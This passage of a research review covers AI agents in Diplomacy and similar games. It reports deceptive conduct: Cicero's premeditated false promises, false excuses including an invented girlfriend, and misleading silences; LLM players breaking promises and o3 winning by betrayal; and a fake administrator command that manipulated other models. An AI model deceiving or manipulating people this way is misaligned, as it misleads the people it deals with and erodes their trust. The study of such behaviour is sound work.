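| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 50 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 50 | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, or even than BRBot. In a much larger set of games against other programs, though, both versions of Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot scored 18%. The team thinks BRBot had learned to exploit mistakes that the imitation policy makes but strong players do not. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is the best evidence that human data helped, since their training was otherwise very similar.

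Diplodocus learned to form and break alliances without words. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls a game in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of his Austrian home centres. It then repeatedly supported his units when the support had no tactical use, and he took this as an offer to work together. When he left himself slightly open, it immediately launched a crippling attack.

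### How Cicero tied its messages to its plans

Later in 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which plays the full game, including conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a system whose main parts are a planner based on piKL and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on almost 13 million messages from human games. An "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to, connects the two parts.

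To train this connection, the team labelled each human message with the moves that its sender and recipient would probably make if the conversation ended there. They trained the labelling model only on turns in which players seemed truthful, so the labels reflected what a message proposed even if its sender was lying. The language model then learned to write messages that matched the labels.

During a game, Cicero repeats this process every time it sends or receives a message:

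1. It predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation. A promise to retreat, for example, makes retreating more likely in the anchor policy, but the planner also considers whether the player would gain by breaking the promise.
2. It chooses its own best moves against these predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what a person would do after the same conversation.
3. It picks the moves it wants from the other player, but only from those the player might plausibly make.
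4. The language model writes several candidate messages based on both sets of moves.
5. Filters remove messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan, or would reduce Cicero's expected score, for instance by warning a victim of an attack.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game and won an eight-game tournament within the league. Its opponents were not told they were playing against an AI, and no in-game message suggested that anyone had noticed.

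Cicero's result does not show how much its conversation with other players contributed. Each negotiation lasted only five minutes, so players had little time to question an odd message. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most games but finds that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. Cicero's planner considered only how a message would affect moves in the current turn, so it could not deliberately build trust for later turns.

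### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues say that the planner made Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful" to the players it wrote to, but they acknowledge that some messages contradicted its plans. In one test, experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan. In another, the filter for such contradictions caught 65% of them. If both figures held in the league, about 3% of the messages Cicero sent, or more than 100, would have contradicted its plans.

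*AI Deception* (2023) gives examples that the original paper did not report. In one game, Cicero, playing as France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England it would help defend that sea, and told Germany that England trusted it. The critics call this premeditated deception because Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep. In other cases, it broke an agreement with Russia and explained an absence by telling a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

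Zijlstra's account in *AI Finds A Way* supports part of each side's case. He says Cicero's messages generally matched its plans, because lying can lose a player the trust they need. But when Cicero planned to attack someone, every honest message would have given the plan away, so its message filter rejected them all and it went silent. Afterwards, it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time. This excuse was false, but players often accepted it and kept working with Cicero.

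Cicero's developers counted a message as honest if it matched the moves Cicero planned at the time. A promise could pass this test and still be broken later, because Cicero kept recalculating its plan. The test also cannot detect a false excuse or an invented girlfriend, since neither describes a move. The critics, however, inferred Cicero's intentions from its messages. A record of its plans when it promised to defend England would be better evidence of whether it ever intended to.

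*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that Cicero's deception came from pursuing an advantage in a game where revealing hostile plans hurts a player's chances, and that it was not a design goal. This explanation fits Cicero's silences well, because the developers had chosen to block messages that would lower its score. Cicero could therefore mislead people by saying nothing, even when all its messages were true.

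### Language models without special training

More recent work tests general-purpose language models on Diplomacy. Early in 2025, many of them struggled with the rules. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish a minimal version of the game with a single player.

Much of the difficulty lay in how researchers described the board. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave models a text listing each unit's surroundings, nearby enemies and legal moves. Even models with 24 billion parameters could then play complete games with negotiation. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of the model Devstral-Small. The score combined years survived, centres held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 at 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4.

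Results depended heavily on the instructions. The models tended to leave their units where they were, and a more aggressive prompt raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from 3 in 10 games to 9 in 10. Scores from a single prompt may therefore be a poor measure of what a model can do. Stronger models have also been released since.

Duffy and colleagues also used a language model to check whether four models kept their promises in the next set of orders. The table shows the share of promises each model broke over eight games.

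| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom, but incompetence could explain much of this pattern. A promise to stay neutral requires no action, while a promise of support requires an order that exactly matches the other unit's move, and models often got such orders wrong. The automatic check counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so the figures cannot be used to distinguish betrayal from error.

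Negotiation could also hold a strong player back. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 points with them, and that smaller lead could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory.

Models could be quite easy to manipulate. In another experiment, every country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of talks to change this. Lies improved relations in 11% of attempts, while messages containing a fake command from an administrator did so in 31%. Mistral Small, a small model, played all the other countries, so stronger models might be harder to manipulate.

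Public accounts of individual games are more colourful but weaker evidence. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* describes dozens of games between seven leading models, some lasting 36 hours. According to *AI Diplomacy*, a Product Hunt launch post by the makers of one such contest, o3 won by lying and betraying its allies, while Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing.

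Researchers have since used newer models and other maps. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven Claude Opus 4.6 agents play a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China, each with the character of a historical state.

### When everyone can do well

In ordinary Diplomacy, a higher score for one player always means a lower score for someone else. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) removes this feature. According to *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), each player earns points every year equal to its supply centres minus its units. The game lasts a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its own points, so there is no single winner.

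Suppose two neighbours have five centres each. If both disband all their units, each earns 5 points a year. If both keep two units for protection, each earns 3. If only one stays armed and captures three centres, it earns 8 − 2 = 6 and its neighbour earns 2. In that year, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which disarming is the cooperative choice.

The new scoring makes it easier to tell poor cooperation from poor play. A low total means that the players used their centres to support armies, whereas scores in the standard game add up to 100% however well the players cooperate. When the game's designers tested agents built on language models, the best ones achieved high total welfare, but players who stayed armed could exploit them, much as defectors exploit unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma.

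### Separating the difficulties

Diplomacy has more than two players, who need allies but cannot be sure who their allies are, and whose alliances change. Other games include only some of these problems.

In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced Pluribus, a six-player poker program that learned by self-play without human data and searched ahead during each hand. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of about 5 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, after a correction for luck. Its low-regret learning method is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium with six players, and even an equilibrium policy could lose if the others worked together. Self-play still succeeded despite the game having six players, although it failed in Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that it was enough in poker because the game offers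 few chances to cooperate.

Hide-and-seek requires cooperation only within fixed teams. In a 2019 OpenAI study, Bowen Baker and colleagues gave every hider a point when all the hiders were out of sight and took a point away when a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. Hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, seekers learned to use ramps to climb over, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. The game is zero-sum between the teams, and team-mates share the same reward, so nobody gains by betraying a partner. The contest also rewards each team for finding better ways to coordinate.

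In Among Us, the teams are fixed but hidden. Crew members do tasks on a spaceship while a few impostors try to kill them, and the players meet to discuss whom to eject. In 2025, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues trained language models to play a version of this game without human examples. The models learned to listen by predicting the impostor from the discussion, and learned to speak by getting a reward when their messages moved other crew members' beliefs towards the real impostor. The agents began to accuse suspects and offer evidence, and won about twice as often as agents trained with standard reinforcement learning.

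The reward for speaking works because all crew members want the same thing. A Diplomacy player can't assume that giving an ally more accurate beliefs will help, since an ally who understands the position better may decide to attack. Hidden teams also make deception a normal part of play. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning models are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes newer models playing a similar game, Blood on the Clocktower, in which some carry out elaborate joint bluffs and others expose those bluffs by pooling what they know.

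Baker's 2020 paper on randomised, uncertain social preferences studied how teams form. In each training episode, an agent's reward was a randomly weighted sum of everyone's rewards. Each agent saw only a noisy version of the weights, so it had to work out from a partner's behaviour whether its own reward counted towards the partner's. Helping a partner that had helped before therefore tended to increase an agent's own reward.

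Agents trained with randomised preferences learned to return favours, take account of reputation and form teams, and they achieved higher total rewards than selfish learners in several social dilemmas. The designer randomises preferences only to vary the agents' experience, and does not have to find one set of weights that makes cooperation work. But the agents learned to recognise friends among others with the same training, and people may signal friendship differently. DORA had this problem when it played with agents that had learned from human games.
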